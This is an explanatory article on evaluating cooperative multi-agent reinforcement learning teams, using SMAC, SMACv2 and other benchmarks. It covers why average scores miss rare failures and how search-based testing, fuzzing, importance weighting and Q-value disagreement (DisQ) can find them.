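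Symmetry makes such standoffs hard to escape. If two robots follow the same deterministic rule in mirror-image situations, their actions mirror each other and their situations stay symmetric. Randomness can break the symmetry. If each robot independently gives way with probability q, exactly one does so with probability 2q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of one half at q = 1/2. At that value, the chance that they are still stuck after ten attempts is about one in a thousand. But designers often switch this randomness off after training and let each unit take its most probable action, as Altmann and colleagues did with their learning agents. Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, trace these deadlocks to robots that must each decide how to pass without communicating their intentions.

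### A teammate out of sight

Zhao and colleagues used a simpler test to show how cooperation can fail when each agent observes only its own position. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid had to touch two buttons within 20 steps. Trained with QMIX, each agent learned to take the shortest path to the nearer button. When one agent crashed and stood still during testing, the other touched its own button and then wandered until time ran out.

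In training, the agent's partner was on the way to the other button, so the agent had no reason to learn to walk on after touching its own. In the test, it observed the same things as it would have with a working partner, so nothing could prompt it to change its behaviour. An agent that had trained with crashes had the same narrow view but walked on to the second button, so the view did not make the failure inevitable.

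In other cases a unit with a narrow view cannot cover both possibilities. Suppose that the soldiers sometimes move out of the medic's sight, and that they go left 99 times in 100 and right once. If the medic flies left, the team gains 20 points when it guesses correctly and loses 200 when it doesn't, compared with staying put. The expected gain is

0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 200 = 17.8 points,

so the policy with the highest return flies left every time. Once in a hundred times, the medic ends up alone among the enemy. More training would not change this, because flying left remains the better choice until the soldiers go right more than once in 11 times. Only extra information would help, such as a message from the soldiers or a memory of which way they were facing.

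But a wider view is not always better. In a team of three drones, Lamenza and colleagues hid each drone's farther teammate from it, and the mean mission time fell from 84.5 to 47.0 seconds with no change to the policy. The same restriction slowed missions for teams of nine or more.

### Never seen, or seen too rarely

Some of these configurations never occurred in training. The Marines had never fought beside a crashed teammate, and Altmann and colleagues' agents had never met anyone at the door. Others occurred too rarely to have much influence on the policy, and longer training provides more examples only of these.

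A configuration can be common among episodes and still rare in the training data, as the drones show. If team sizes from one to eight are equally likely, one episode in eight has a single drone. But at every step a team of eight contributes eight units' experience, and a single drone contributes one. If all episodes last equally long, single drones supply 1/(1 + 2 + … + 8) = 1/36 of the experience, or less than 3 per cent, while teams of eight supply 22 per cent. When Lamenza and colleagues made small teams more frequent to compensate, the single drone's success rate rose by 9.7 percentage points. They trained each policy only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

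Unit mixes can also be rare in training or absent from it. MMM2 always gives the team one Medivac, so training on it never includes a team with two. SMACv2, the successor to SMAC, draws the unit types at random. In the version that *MUTE* (2026) describes, each of ten units has a 45 per cent chance of being a Marine, a 45 per cent chance of being a Marauder and a 10 per cent chance of being a Medivac. If the draws are independent, 35 per cent of teams have no Medivac, 19 per cent have two, and about one team in 600 has five or more. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same distinction between rare and absent mixes to design tests. In the easier test, training uses random mixtures of three unit types and testing uses teams of a single type, which random mixing can occasionally produce. In the harder test, training uses only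 single-type teams and testing uses mixtures, which never occurred in training.

How often a configuration appears in training does not alone predict whether a policy will fail on it. The drones had never trained in teams larger than eight, yet the mean mission time fell from 24.6 seconds with eight drones to 15.5 with twenty. Each drone observes at most its seven nearest teammates, so what it observes in a team of twenty is similar to what it observed in training. Teams of two took longer than a single drone, at 149 seconds against 119, even though they had received extra training.

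Whether a configuration is unusual also depends on how the tester defines it. SMAC policies often control small teams during training, because units die in most battles. But by the time a team is down to six, the enemy has usually lost units too. A policy may therefore never have trained on six soldiers facing a full-strength army at the start of a battle, even though it has controlled six soldiers thousands of times.

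## Why does a good average score miss these situations?

Researchers usually judge a trained team by *average-case evaluation*. They run it on episodes drawn from a standard distribution and report its mean return or the share of battles it won. This score can miss a rare failure for two reasons. The configuration may be so uncommon that it never comes up in the test, or comes up too rarely to move the mean. Or it may come up, and the team does something its designers would object to, but the episode still counts as a success. Running more test episodes helps only when the problem is rarity.

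### The chance of meeting a rare configuration

Samvelyan and colleagues established the usual way of testing in SMAC. They pause training every 10,000 steps and run 32 test episodes with random exploration switched off. The score is the percentage of those episodes that the team wins. They repeat the training five times and plot the median score.

Suppose a configuration occurs in a fraction p of episodes, independently each time. One episode misses it with probability 1 − p, and n episodes all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

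1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1/500, a test of 32 episodes has about a 6 per cent chance of including the configuration. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes 1,497 episodes, because 0.998ⁿ, the chance that n episodes all miss the configuration, has to fall to 0.05. One in 500 is not extreme, since teams with five or more Medivacs are slightly rarer than that in the ten-unit version of SMACv2 described earlier.

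We can also use the formula in reverse. If a type of failure happened in 9 per cent of all episodes, one 32-episode test in 20 would still contain no such failure. A test of 32 episodes without a failure therefore rules out only fairly common types of failure.

The effect on the mean is smaller still. Suppose a team wins 95 per cent of its ordinary battles and loses every battle that starts in the one-in-500 configuration. Its overall win rate falls by 0.95/500, or 0.19 percentage points. The standard error of a win rate measured over 32 episodes is √(0.95 × 0.05/32), or about 3.9 points, which is about 20 times the fall in the win rate.

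| Test episodes | Chance of at least one rare start | Expected number of rare starts | Standard error of the win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.04 | 4.9 |
| 32 | 6% | 0.06 | 3.9 |
| 320 | 47% | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 4 | 0.5 |
| 53,000 | over 99.9% | 106 | 0.09 |

The last row gives roughly the number of episodes a tester would need for the 0.19-point drop to be twice the standard error, assuming the tester already knew that the win rate should be exactly 95 per cent. Noticing the failure through the win rate takes about 35 times as many episodes as having a good chance of meeting it once. Examining individual episodes takes much less testing, provided that somebody knows what to look for.

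Most published tests are in the upper rows. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, recommend 32 episodes each time training pauses for testing and 320 for the best policy at the end. Of the 75 papers on cooperative teams they reviewed, many left out the number of test episodes, and a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

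Some projects do run enough episodes, but then reduce them to an average. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained each team for 10 million steps and ran 20 test episodes every 2,000 steps, for a total of 100,000 test episodes per training run. About 200 of these would start in any given one-in-500 configuration, but they are spread over 5,000 successive versions of the policy, and the published curves show only win rates. *MASTARS* (2026) describes sets of 2,000 SMACv2 episodes by their average return and average win rate. Each set probably includes about four episodes that start in any given one-in-500 configuration, and neither average would show what the team did in them.

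Whether one in 500 episodes is rare enough to ignore depends on how often the policy will run. A policy that runs 1,000 episodes a day will encounter the configuration about twice a day.

### How the cases multiply

There are also many rare configurations. A SMACv2 team of ten, with three possible unit types, can have 66 different mixes. If a tester also records which quarter of the map each unit is in and whether its health is high, medium or low, each unit fits one of 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 descriptions, and the team can have about 3.2 billion combinations. Trying each combination once would take almost nine years at a million battles a day, and this count excludes the enemy.

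A tester would not need to try them all, because a policy will behave much the same in most neighbouring cases. But it is hard to know in advance which differences matter. The simulated drones in the previous section coped well in teams of twenty, a size they had never trained in, but did badly in teams of two, even though they had trained in teams of that size.

The designers of the test also decide which combinations are rare. SMACv2 makes Banelings and a very powerful unit called the Colossus as rare as Medivacs. Its documentation explains that Medivacs cannot attack, so battles with many of them become strange and very long. With many Banelings, the team learns to hide in a corner and wait for the enemy's Banelings to blow themselves up. Keeping such battles rare is reasonable in a benchmark that compares learning algorithms, but it also gives some of the configurations known to produce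 odd behaviour very little weight in the average.

### Thirty-two nearly identical battles

The detection formula assumes that every test episode has some chance of including the configuration. In the original SMAC, this chance is often zero because each scenario fixes the line-up and starting positions.

Ellis and colleagues tested how much the battles vary in practice. They trained teams whose units received only the current time step and their own identifying number. Such a policy, which they call open-loop, can do little more than replay a memorised series of orders. They used QMIX and also MAPPO, which is a policy gradient method, and trained ordinary teams for comparison.

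On four maps, the MAPPO teams without observations did as well as the ordinary ones. They still had some information about the game, because they could see which actions were available, and an attack is available only when its target is in range. Both methods failed to learn a good open-loop policy on only four maps, including the narrow-passage scenario. QMIX's open-loop policy performed well even on MMM2, where one might expect a Medivac to need to know which soldiers are hurt.

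In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues recorded thousands of battles fought by normally trained QMIX teams. They then trained new networks to predict the original network's estimate of the team's value with parts of the input hidden. On MMM2, the typical error was 3.8 per cent of the average value with nothing hidden, and about 8 per cent with all the information about units hidden. Hiding only the teammates' health raised it to 4.2 per cent. Each unit could still observe its own health, so some of this information remained. But the most likely reason for the small increase is that the battle unfolds in nearly the same way each time, so the time step alone gives a good idea of how badly the units are hurt.

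This means 32 SMAC episodes are closer to 32 repetitions of one battle than to 32 different situations. A Medivac that flies to where the wounded usually are may get the same win rate as one that responds to wounds. The two would behave differently if the soldiers started the battle badly hurt, but that never happens in the standard test.

SMACv2 addresses this problem by varying the unit types and starting each episode either with the two armies placed as mirror images or with the team surrounded by enemies. The open-loop policy could not learn to play well on any SMACv2 map. Much of the added difficulty comes from the starting positions, since MAPPO won nearly 100 per cent of its five-unit battles when Ellis and colleagues removed the random starts.

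Recent results show the same gap between the two benchmarks. In *MAGIC* (2026), QMIX won 92.4 per cent of battles on a SMAC map with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side. It won 36.8 per cent of SMACv2 battles in which each team had five units drawn at random from Stalkers, Zealots and Colossi. The paper's own method won 97.8 per cent on the SMAC map and 66.5 per cent in SMACv2. Training time also affects these figures. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports only 26 per cent for QMIX in the same SMACv2 scenario after 2.9 million steps.

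Researchers still use the original maps, although Gorsane and colleagues found that the best win rates on most of the popular ones were already close to 100 per cent by 2021. The main comparison in *MA-JEPA* (2026) uses eight of them. SMACv2 tests a much wider range of situations, but its score is still an average over them. It uses the same probabilities in training and testing, so a team with five Medivacs is as rare in the test as it was in training.

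### Failures that count as successes

A good average score misses the decoy medic because flying ahead raises both the win rate and the return in the invented figures from earlier, not because the behaviour is rare. Running more battles in that configuration would only make a tester more confident in a policy that usually gets the medic killed.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust the return or the win rate when the two diverge. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its new method gets a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2 but a similar win rate. It argues that the return is the better measure because the learner's objective is to maximise it. The return is a fair measure for comparing learning algorithms, but a less convincing one for judging whether a team does what its designers want,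 given the Stalkers whose return rose as they stopped winning.

In a recent experiment with language models, a good score did not show how the work was done. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained small language models to play several games, including the cooking game Overcooked. At each decision, the model controlling a cook chooses from a short menu of feasible actions, such as picking up an onion, and ordinary code carries out the movement. Both cooks train on the number of soups the team delivers.

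In one kitchen, called Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate halves, each with everything needed to make soup. The trained pair delivered an average of 6.80 soups per episode, compared with 0.20 for the same model before training. One cook chose to wait in 72 per cent of its decisions, while the other spent about 69 per cent of its decisions loading onions. They never passed anything to each other across the counter. Someone who saw only the score could mistake this for successful teamwork.

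Mao and Perrault then ran each cook alone. One delivered four soups and the other two, so both had learned the whole task. For comparison, they trained a pair in a kitchen called Forced Coordination, where neither cook can reach everything. That pair delivered 7.57 soups together and none when either cook worked alone. The two scores are similar, but only the second is evidence that the cooks learned to work together.

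Their description of the first pair as one worker and one idler is probably too strong. The pair delivered 2.8 more soups than the better cook did alone, so the second cook must have helped. It chose to wait in 72 per cent of its decisions, but it may have spent less of its time waiting, because a wait may be shorter than a trip across the kitchen. The models made a decision on 71 per cent of time steps on average. If that figure holds for this cook and each wait lasted one step, it waited for about half of the episode (0.72 × 0.71). Mao and Perrault checked this division of work in only one training run.

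An idle cook may be acceptable if the only goal is to make soup, but the idleness matters if the designers were relying on the score as evidence that the pair cooperates, for instance before moving them to a kitchen where they have to share the work.

The average can also hide an improvement. In Commons Harvest, another of the games, seven players pick apples from six patches, and a patch dies permanently once it is empty. Training raised the harvest from about 77 apples to 98, a moderate gain given how much the harvest varied between episodes. The change in the patches was much clearer. Untrained players had destroyed all six by about halfway through the episode, while trained players still had two or three at the end.

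### Statistics that add to the mean

The simplest addition is to report figures for each unit type, such as how often the medic dies or how many of its actions are heals. Even a count of medic deaths would expose the decoy behaviour in a test that used only the configuration where the medic flies ahead. But a per-type figure is still an average over configurations. If the medic dies in 95 per cent of the one-in-500 battles and 10 per cent of the others, its overall death rate is 10.17 per cent, which nobody would notice was higher than 10 per cent.

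A *worst-group score* is the lowest average score among groups of episodes, such as one group for each mix of unit types. If a configuration has its own group, a team that always loses in it scores zero, however rare the configuration is. The tester has to set the number of episodes in each group, because random sampling would leave the rare groups almost empty. Testing 66 mixes with 32 episodes each takes 2,112 episodes.

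The lowest of many scores can be low just by chance. If the true win rate were 95 per cent in all 66 groups, there would still be a 74 per cent chance that at least one group won 27 or fewer of its 32 battles. The tester should therefore run the worst group again with fresh episodes before concluding that anything is wrong.

Episodes are hard to group when nobody knows which feature of a configuration causes the problem. A *tail average*, also called conditional value at risk, needs no groups because it averages the returns of only the worst episodes, such as the lowest 1 per cent. Suppose the mean return is 330, the worst ordinary episodes score 120, and episodes in the one-in-500 configuration score 20. In a test of 1,000 episodes, the lowest 1 per cent is ten episodes, and on average two of them come from the rare configuration. Those two lower the tail average from 120 to 100, but they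 lower the overall mean by only about 0.6.

A tail average is useful only with a graded score, because if battles are scored only as wins or losses, any team that loses at least 1 per cent of them has a tail average of zero. A tail average also doesn't reveal the decoy medic, because the team's returns are higher when the medic flies ahead than they would be if it stayed behind. Detecting the decoy requires a measure of the medic itself, calculated separately for the configurations in which it flies ahead.

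Some of the statistics that researchers recommend can hide rare failures. Samvelyan and colleagues advise using the median of several training runs to avoid the effect of outliers. Gorsane and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Both are sensible for comparing algorithms, where one unusual run can distort the result. But if five runs end with win rates of 97, 96, 95, 94 and 10 per cent, the median is 95, and someone who deploys the fifth policy will get a far lower win rate. Gorsane and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each threshold. A profile would show that one run in five failed, but not which configurations it failed in.

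None of these statistics covers a configuration that the test never includes. However many standard episodes a tester runs on MMM2, counting the Medivac's deaths, grouping the battles by how they developed and averaging the worst 1 per cent will give no evidence about a team with two Medivacs. To get that evidence, the tester has to start episodes from other configurations, either chosen by hand or found by a program that searches for ones in which the team fails.

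## How can testers search for configurations in which the team fails?

Testers who choose the starting configurations themselves don't have to wait for a rare one to turn up. They can start an episode from any configuration that the simulator allows and use the result to decide where to start the next one. Software engineers call this *search-based testing*. Each *test case* is a starting configuration from which the trained policy runs for one episode. The search has three parts:

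- a generator, which proposes test cases;
- a fitness function, which scores each episode by how close it came to a failure;
- an oracle, which is the rule that decides whether the episode counts as a failure.

For cooperative teams, Gross and colleagues use the return as the fitness and treat a lower return as closer to failure. Their oracle classifies an episode as a failure if its return falls below a set threshold.

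A graded fitness score helps. If the score recorded only wins and losses, a narrow win would count the same as an easy one, so the search could not progress from the narrow win towards a defeat.

### A genetic search on a small team

A genetic algorithm improves a set of candidates over several rounds by keeping the best ones, mixing them and making small random changes. Take a team of two soldiers and a medic whose enemies always start in the same place. Two numbers give each unit's position and one gives its health, so a test case is a list of nine numbers. With the settings that Gross and colleagues used, the search would run as follows:

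1. The program draws 200 random lists within the allowed ranges.
2. It runs the policy for one episode from each list and records the return.
3. It keeps the two lists with the lowest returns as parents.
4. It builds 200 new lists, taking each of the nine numbers from one parent or the other at random.
5. It changes each number by a small random amount with probability 0.1, which alters about 61 per cent of the new lists.
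6. The new lists replace the old ones, and the program goes back to step 2.

Testers can run five rounds with 1,000 episodes. Suppose the soldiers start far apart in one parent and the medic starts next to the enemy in the other. Some of the new lists will combine both problems, and the team may do worse in them than in either parent.

In one of their experiments, the team failed in 16.3 per cent of the genetic search's episodes, compared with 5 per cent of random episodes. But the search worked poorly in some of their other environments, because the lists held only the units' starting positions and the simulator redrew everything else at random each time. In a game where a knight and a healing wizard fight zombies, the positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in return. A low return was nearly always bad luck, and restarting from the same positions would rarely reproduce it.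 Testers can reduce this problem by putting more of the starting configuration into the list. They can also run each list several times, although that uses more of the budget.

### Learning from the failures of weaker policies

A search guided by return is also less effective when the policy is good. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that a well-trained agent earns high returns almost everywhere, so the return does little to show where to look. The paper's method uses human knowledge of which versions of a task are difficult, and it reduced testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

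An earlier solution was to learn from agents that fail more often. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used the record of an agent's training, when it was still making many mistakes. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and how far training had progressed. To test the final agent, they drew thousands of ordinary starting conditions, which took almost no computation because no episode had to run. They then ran the agent only from the condition with the highest predicted risk, and repeated both steps until the agent failed.

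They tried this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. They tested five agents on each task. For the car, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure was 1,000 with random testing and 5 with the predictor. For the humanoid, it was 110,000 with random testing and 33 with the predictor. The median reduction was 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the 70 minutes it took to train the humanoid's predictor, the humanoid search was only about 61 times faster than random testing.

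The predictor only has to rank the starting conditions correctly, so the method still works if every predicted risk is ten times too high. But the final agent must fail in much the same places as the weaker ones, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if it doesn't. Suppose an early version of the medic's team often lost when the soldiers started far apart, and the final team has learned to regroup but has also begun to use the medic as a decoy. The predictor would still rate scattered starts as risky, and the training record would contain few examples of the decoy.

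More recent work shows how much failures can change during training. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran configurations from the training records of three agents with the final versions. Only 2 to 10 per cent of the outcomes changed, but most of the recorded outcomes were successes, and failures changed more often. Their counts imply that the final agents succeeded in roughly 60 per cent of the configurations recorded as failures for a parking car and a humanoid, and in 38 per cent for a self-driving car. The self-driving car also failed in 291 configurations where an earlier version had succeeded. Some of these changes may be due to chance.

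Xu and colleagues built a predictor that simulates several episodes from a given starting configuration, using a learned model of the agent and its environment, and averages the predicted chance of failure. In the parking task, they ran the 50 configurations that each predictor rated most dangerous. On average, their predictor found 6.6 new failures, compared with 2.7 for one that uses only the starting configuration, as the 2018 predictor did, and 0.5 for random testing.

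They counted only new failures because some searches start from recorded failures and may find them again. When they paired each predictor with its best search method, theirs found 29, 22 and 79 per cent more new failures than its strongest rival on the three tasks. The 22 per cent gain, on the humanoid, could be due to chance. All the agents in both studies acted alone, so it isn't known whether the savings would be as large for a team.

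### Fuzzing and the search for variety

*Fuzzing* is an older software-testing technique in which a program feeds random inputs to the software under test, then makes small changes to the most promising ones. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapted it to learned policies. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of starting states. It changes one slightly, runs the policy from there, and records any failure. If the policy doesn't fail, the changed state joins the pool when its return is lower than the original's, or when the episode passed through an unusual sequence of states, as measured by a statistical model of earlier episodes. MDPFuzz picks a state more often if small changes to it have a large effect on the return.

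Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reimplemented the method and tested it on seven tasks. Fuzzing found more failures than random testing in six. The exception was a moon-landing task in which the policy failed from only about 0.5 per cent of starting states, the lowest failure rate of the seven. A simpler version without the rule that rewards unusual sequences found at least as many failures in every task, and usually took less than half the time.

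They also found two serious bugs in the original code for cooperative navigation, the only team task in the 2021 evaluation. One caused the program to store an episode's final state instead of its initial state, so later tests often began with the task almost over. The original result for that task is therefore not good evidence that fuzzing works on teams.

A search that keeps only the lowest returns can end up finding only variations of one failure. *Quality-diversity* methods avoid this by keeping the best example of each kind of behaviour. For example, the MAP-Elites algorithm, described in *Quality with Just Enough Diversity in Evolutionary Policy Search* (2024), divides possible behaviours into cells and stores the best solution found in each. Another method, novelty search, rewards only the distance between a new behaviour and those seen before.

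*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used both methods to look for failures, sorting test cases by how the policy behaved in them. On three tasks, this found more failures, and more varied ones, than existing methods did. For the medic's team, a tester could use a grid with the medic's distance from the front line on one axis and the number of surviving soldiers on the other. Failures with scattered soldiers and failures with an isolated medic would then fall in different cells, and the search would keep both.

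*Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to teams with a program called MASTest. The program rewards new behaviour both by single units and by the team as a whole, and it creates new test cases by changing the units' actions at critical moments. In StarCraft II, the failures it found were on average 74 to 370 per cent further apart than those found by other methods, and they included 50 to 500 per cent more distinct patterns. In cooperative navigation, they were 30 to 104 per cent further apart and included 71 to 300 per cent more distinct patterns. These figures measure how varied the failures are, not how often the team fails.

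### Failures that could really happen

When MASTest changes an action, the policy no longer fully controls the team. Suppose a tester forces the medic to fly forward for a few steps and the team then loses. The team evidently recovers badly from that mistake, which matters if an attacker could interfere with the medic or its controls could malfunction. But the trained medic may never make that mistake by itself.

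The same applies when testers falsify what a unit observes, for instance by reporting a wounded soldier as healthy. Gross and colleagues note that most existing tests of cooperative teams disturb observations or actions in this way. Such tests measure resistance to attack. To learn how the team behaves without interference, testers have to vary only the configuration.

A search may find a configuration that the team could never meet. For example, a genetic search might produce a nearly dead medic beside unhurt soldiers, in a game where every unit starts at full health and the enemy always shoots the soldiers first. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem by taking starting conditions only from the agent's training distribution. For the humanoid, they used poses from recordings of another agent that stayed on its feet, which ensured that each pose was one from which it was possible to keep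 standing.

*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) takes more risk to reach situations in the middle of an episode. It restores a recorded moment, changes the units' positions and speeds, and lets the policy continue from there. It also joins the first part of one episode to the last part of another where the two situations look alike. Wang and Xie acknowledge that a joined episode may be one that could not really happen, so they check these episodes after the search.

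Unnatural configurations can still be worth testing. An operator may well buy a second medic even if the team trained with only one. The tester should report three groups of failures separately: those from configurations that occur in normal use, those from configurations that might occur later, and those that needed interference.

### Searching for a diversion that wins

A search for low returns finds configurations in which the team loses, so it will usually miss the decoy medic. To find the decoy, the tester has to score the medic's behaviour.

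One possible score is the medic's *margin*, which is its distance from the nearest enemy minus that of the soldier closest to the enemy. The margin is positive while the medic stays behind the soldiers and negative when it is in front. The fitness of an episode is the smallest margin that the medic reaches. Suppose the first round of a genetic search includes these five configurations (all the numbers are invented):

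| Starting configuration | Return | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy soldiers, enemy far away | 358 | 4 |
| Soldiers far apart | 90 | 3 |
| Medic cut off from the soldiers | 140 | 2.5 |
| Badly hurt soldiers, enemy far away | 350 | 0.5 |
| Healthy soldiers, enemy close | 352 | 1 |

A search for low returns selects the scattered soldiers and the isolated medic as parents, and their offspring are more defeats of the same sort. A search for small margins selects the last two configurations in the table. Some of their offspring combine badly hurt soldiers with a close enemy, which makes the medic fly ahead. The margin drops to −3, and the search has found the decoy, which neither parent contained. The return in that episode is 347, so a search for low returns would have discarded the configuration even if it had come up by chance.

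The oracle has to change as well, or the program will run the episode and record it as a success. In this example, the oracle could flag any episode with a negative margin. That rule is crude because it would also flag episodes in which the medic briefly moves past the soldiers without being in danger. To write a better rule, testers would have to state more exactly what the medic's role requires.

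FairTest is the closest published example of this change of fitness. Wang and Xie wanted to find episodes in which some units did much worse than others, even if the team as a whole did well. They scored each episode with Jain's fairness index,

(x₁ + … + x_N)² / [N × (x₁² + … + x_N²)],

where N is the number of units and xᵢ is the total reward of unit i. The index is 1 when all units receive the same reward, and 1/N when one unit receives everything. In one of their environments, three predators chase a prey and lose points according to their distance from it. If two of them lose 10 points each and the third falls behind and loses 100, the index is 120²/(3 × 10,200), or about 0.47.

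FairTest and four rival methods, including MASTest, each had 18,000 episodes to test teams in three small simulated worlds. FairTest found 221 per cent more unfair episodes on average than the strongest rival. The rivals were designed to find other kinds of failure, so this is weak evidence of which method is better in general. It does support the view that testers mostly find the kind of failure they search for, although FairTest also differs from its rivals in how it creates and selects test cases.

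Jain's index would not work directly on a team trained with one shared reward, because every unit would have the same total reward and the index would always be 1. For the medic, a tester could calculate the index from the damage each unit takes, or use the margin instead.

A search only for small margins will miss defeats in which the medic stays safely behind the soldiers. Testers can search for defeats and small margins together by keeping every test case that no other test case beats on both scores. Wang and Xie use this approach to combine their own measures. A quality-diversity grid would also catch the decoy if the medic's position were one of its axes, because episodes in which the medic flies ahead would have separate cells, but testers would still have to look at the cells in which the team won.

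### From failures to a failure rate

A directed search runs dangerous configurations more often than they occur in normal use, so its failure rate is a poor measure of how often the team normally fails. The team from the previous section, for example, loses every battle in a configuration that occurs once in 500 battles, and 5 per cent of battles in all other configurations. If a tester runs 500 battles in the rare configuration and 500 elsewhere, the team loses all of the first 500 and about 25 of the rest. That is about 52.5 per cent of the total, compared with a true rate of 5.19 per cent in normal use.

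*Importance weighting* corrects for this by counting each failure according to how often its configuration occurs in normal use, compared with how often the tester chose it:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ), with wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of episodes, and cᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 otherwise. The normal probability of configuration xᵢ is p(xᵢ), and q(xᵢ) is the probability with which the tester sampled it. In the example, each defeat in the rare configuration has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, and each of the others has a weight of 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. The estimate is

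(500 × 0.004 + 25 × 1.996)/1,000 = 5.19 per cent.

Uesato and colleagues combined this correction with their failure predictor. They drew starting conditions from their usual distribution and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, so a condition with a predicted risk of 1 per cent had a 10 per cent chance of being kept. To be 95 per cent sure that the estimate was within a factor of three of the true failure rate, they needed 750 episodes for the racing car and 15,000 for the humanoid. Random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000 respectively.

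Better estimates also help designers choose which version of a policy to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of them had never failed and so could not be ranked against each other. With the weighted method, they picked a version that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability went up and down during training, so the latest version was not always the safest.

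The correction works only if every configuration that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected. If the predictor assigns a dangerous configuration a risk of zero, the tester never tries it and the estimate is too low. If the predicted risk is far too small, most tests will miss the configuration, and the few that include it will get an enormous weight. To guard against this, Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests alongside the directed ones, which at most doubles the number of tests.

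The formula is hard to apply to a genetic search, because the chance that the search tries a given configuration depends on the results of earlier episodes. The tester can instead use the search to find a dangerous group of configurations, then separately estimate how often that group occurs and how often the team fails in it. Suppose the search shows that the medic flies ahead when the soldiers start below 40 per cent health with an enemy close by. The tester draws a million normal starting configurations without running any battles, and 2,000 of them fit this description. The tester then runs 400 new battles from configurations in this group, and the medic flies ahead and dies in 380. The estimated rate is 0.002 × 0.95, or about 19 such deaths in every 10,000 battles. The overall rate could be higher, since the medic may also fly ahead in configurations that the search did not find.

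## Can disagreement between the agents' value estimates point to failures?

Most of the searches in the previous section have to run an episode to find out whether a configuration is dangerous. Gross and colleagues propose first running a check that takes little compute, called DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"). It compares the units' estimates of the return from the starting configuration, and the tester runs the episode only if the estimates differ by an unusual amount.

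Disagreement may point to a failure because units trained on one team reward are all estimating the same number. If one unit values its best action at 100 and its teammate values its own best action at 20, at least one of these estimates of what the team will achieve is probably wrong.

### How the method works

A unit's *maximal Q-value* is the highest Q-value among its available actions. For unit i with observation oᵢ in state s, it is

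Mᵢ(s) = max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a),

where the maximum is over the unit's actions a. The total distance D(s) adds up the differences between the maximal Q-values of every pair of units:

D(s) = sum of |Mᵢ(s) − Mⱼ(s)| over all pairs i, j.

Suppose three units have maximal Q-values of −40, −43 and −47. The pairwise differences are 3, 7 and 4, which sum to D = 14. With three units, D is always twice the difference between the highest and lowest values, so the middle value has no effect on it. A single outlier has a bigger effect in larger teams. If nine units estimate −40 and a tenth estimates −47, D is 9 × 7 = 63.

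A state has a *Q-value gap* if D(s) is above a threshold λ. The size of D depends on the game and the number of units, so testers set λ separately for each trained team:

1. They run the team for 25 ordinary episodes and record D at the start of each.
2. They set λ at the 90th percentile of those values.
3. A generator proposes a new starting configuration, either at random or by genetic search.
4. The program calculates D there, which takes one pass through the network for each unit and no play.
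5. If D is above λ, the program runs the episode and applies the oracle. Otherwise it skips the configuration.
6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

In a genetic search, a skipped configuration receives the worst possible fitness, so the search doesn't build on it.

About one random configuration in ten should pass the filter, but a threshold set from 25 episodes is only rough. When Gross and colleagues repeated the calibration many times, an average of 12.8 per cent passed, and the share usually fell between 4.4 and 24.6 per cent. A stricter threshold at the 99th percentile was even less dependable. It should have let through 1 per cent, but the share usually fell between 0.4 and 12.1 per cent.

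### Results in four games

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four small games. In Simple Spread, two to six units have to cover an equal number of landmarks. In Speaker Listener, one unit knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends messages to another unit, which has to go there. In Coin Collector, two units gather coins on a grid. Knight Wizard Zombies has a fighter and a healer.

They trained teams by Q-learning, either with one network shared by all the units or with a separate network for each. Each test had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and skipped configurations counted towards it. They ran every test 25 times. They counted an episode as a failure if its return was in the lowest 5 per cent of returns from random testing of the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5 per cent, or slightly more where many episodes tie at the threshold.

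The table gives the percentage of failures among the episodes that each method ran.

| Game and type of network | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Simple Spread (3 units), shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Simple Spread (3 units), separate | 5.0 | 8.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |
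| Coin Collector, shared | 8.6 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 25.0 |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
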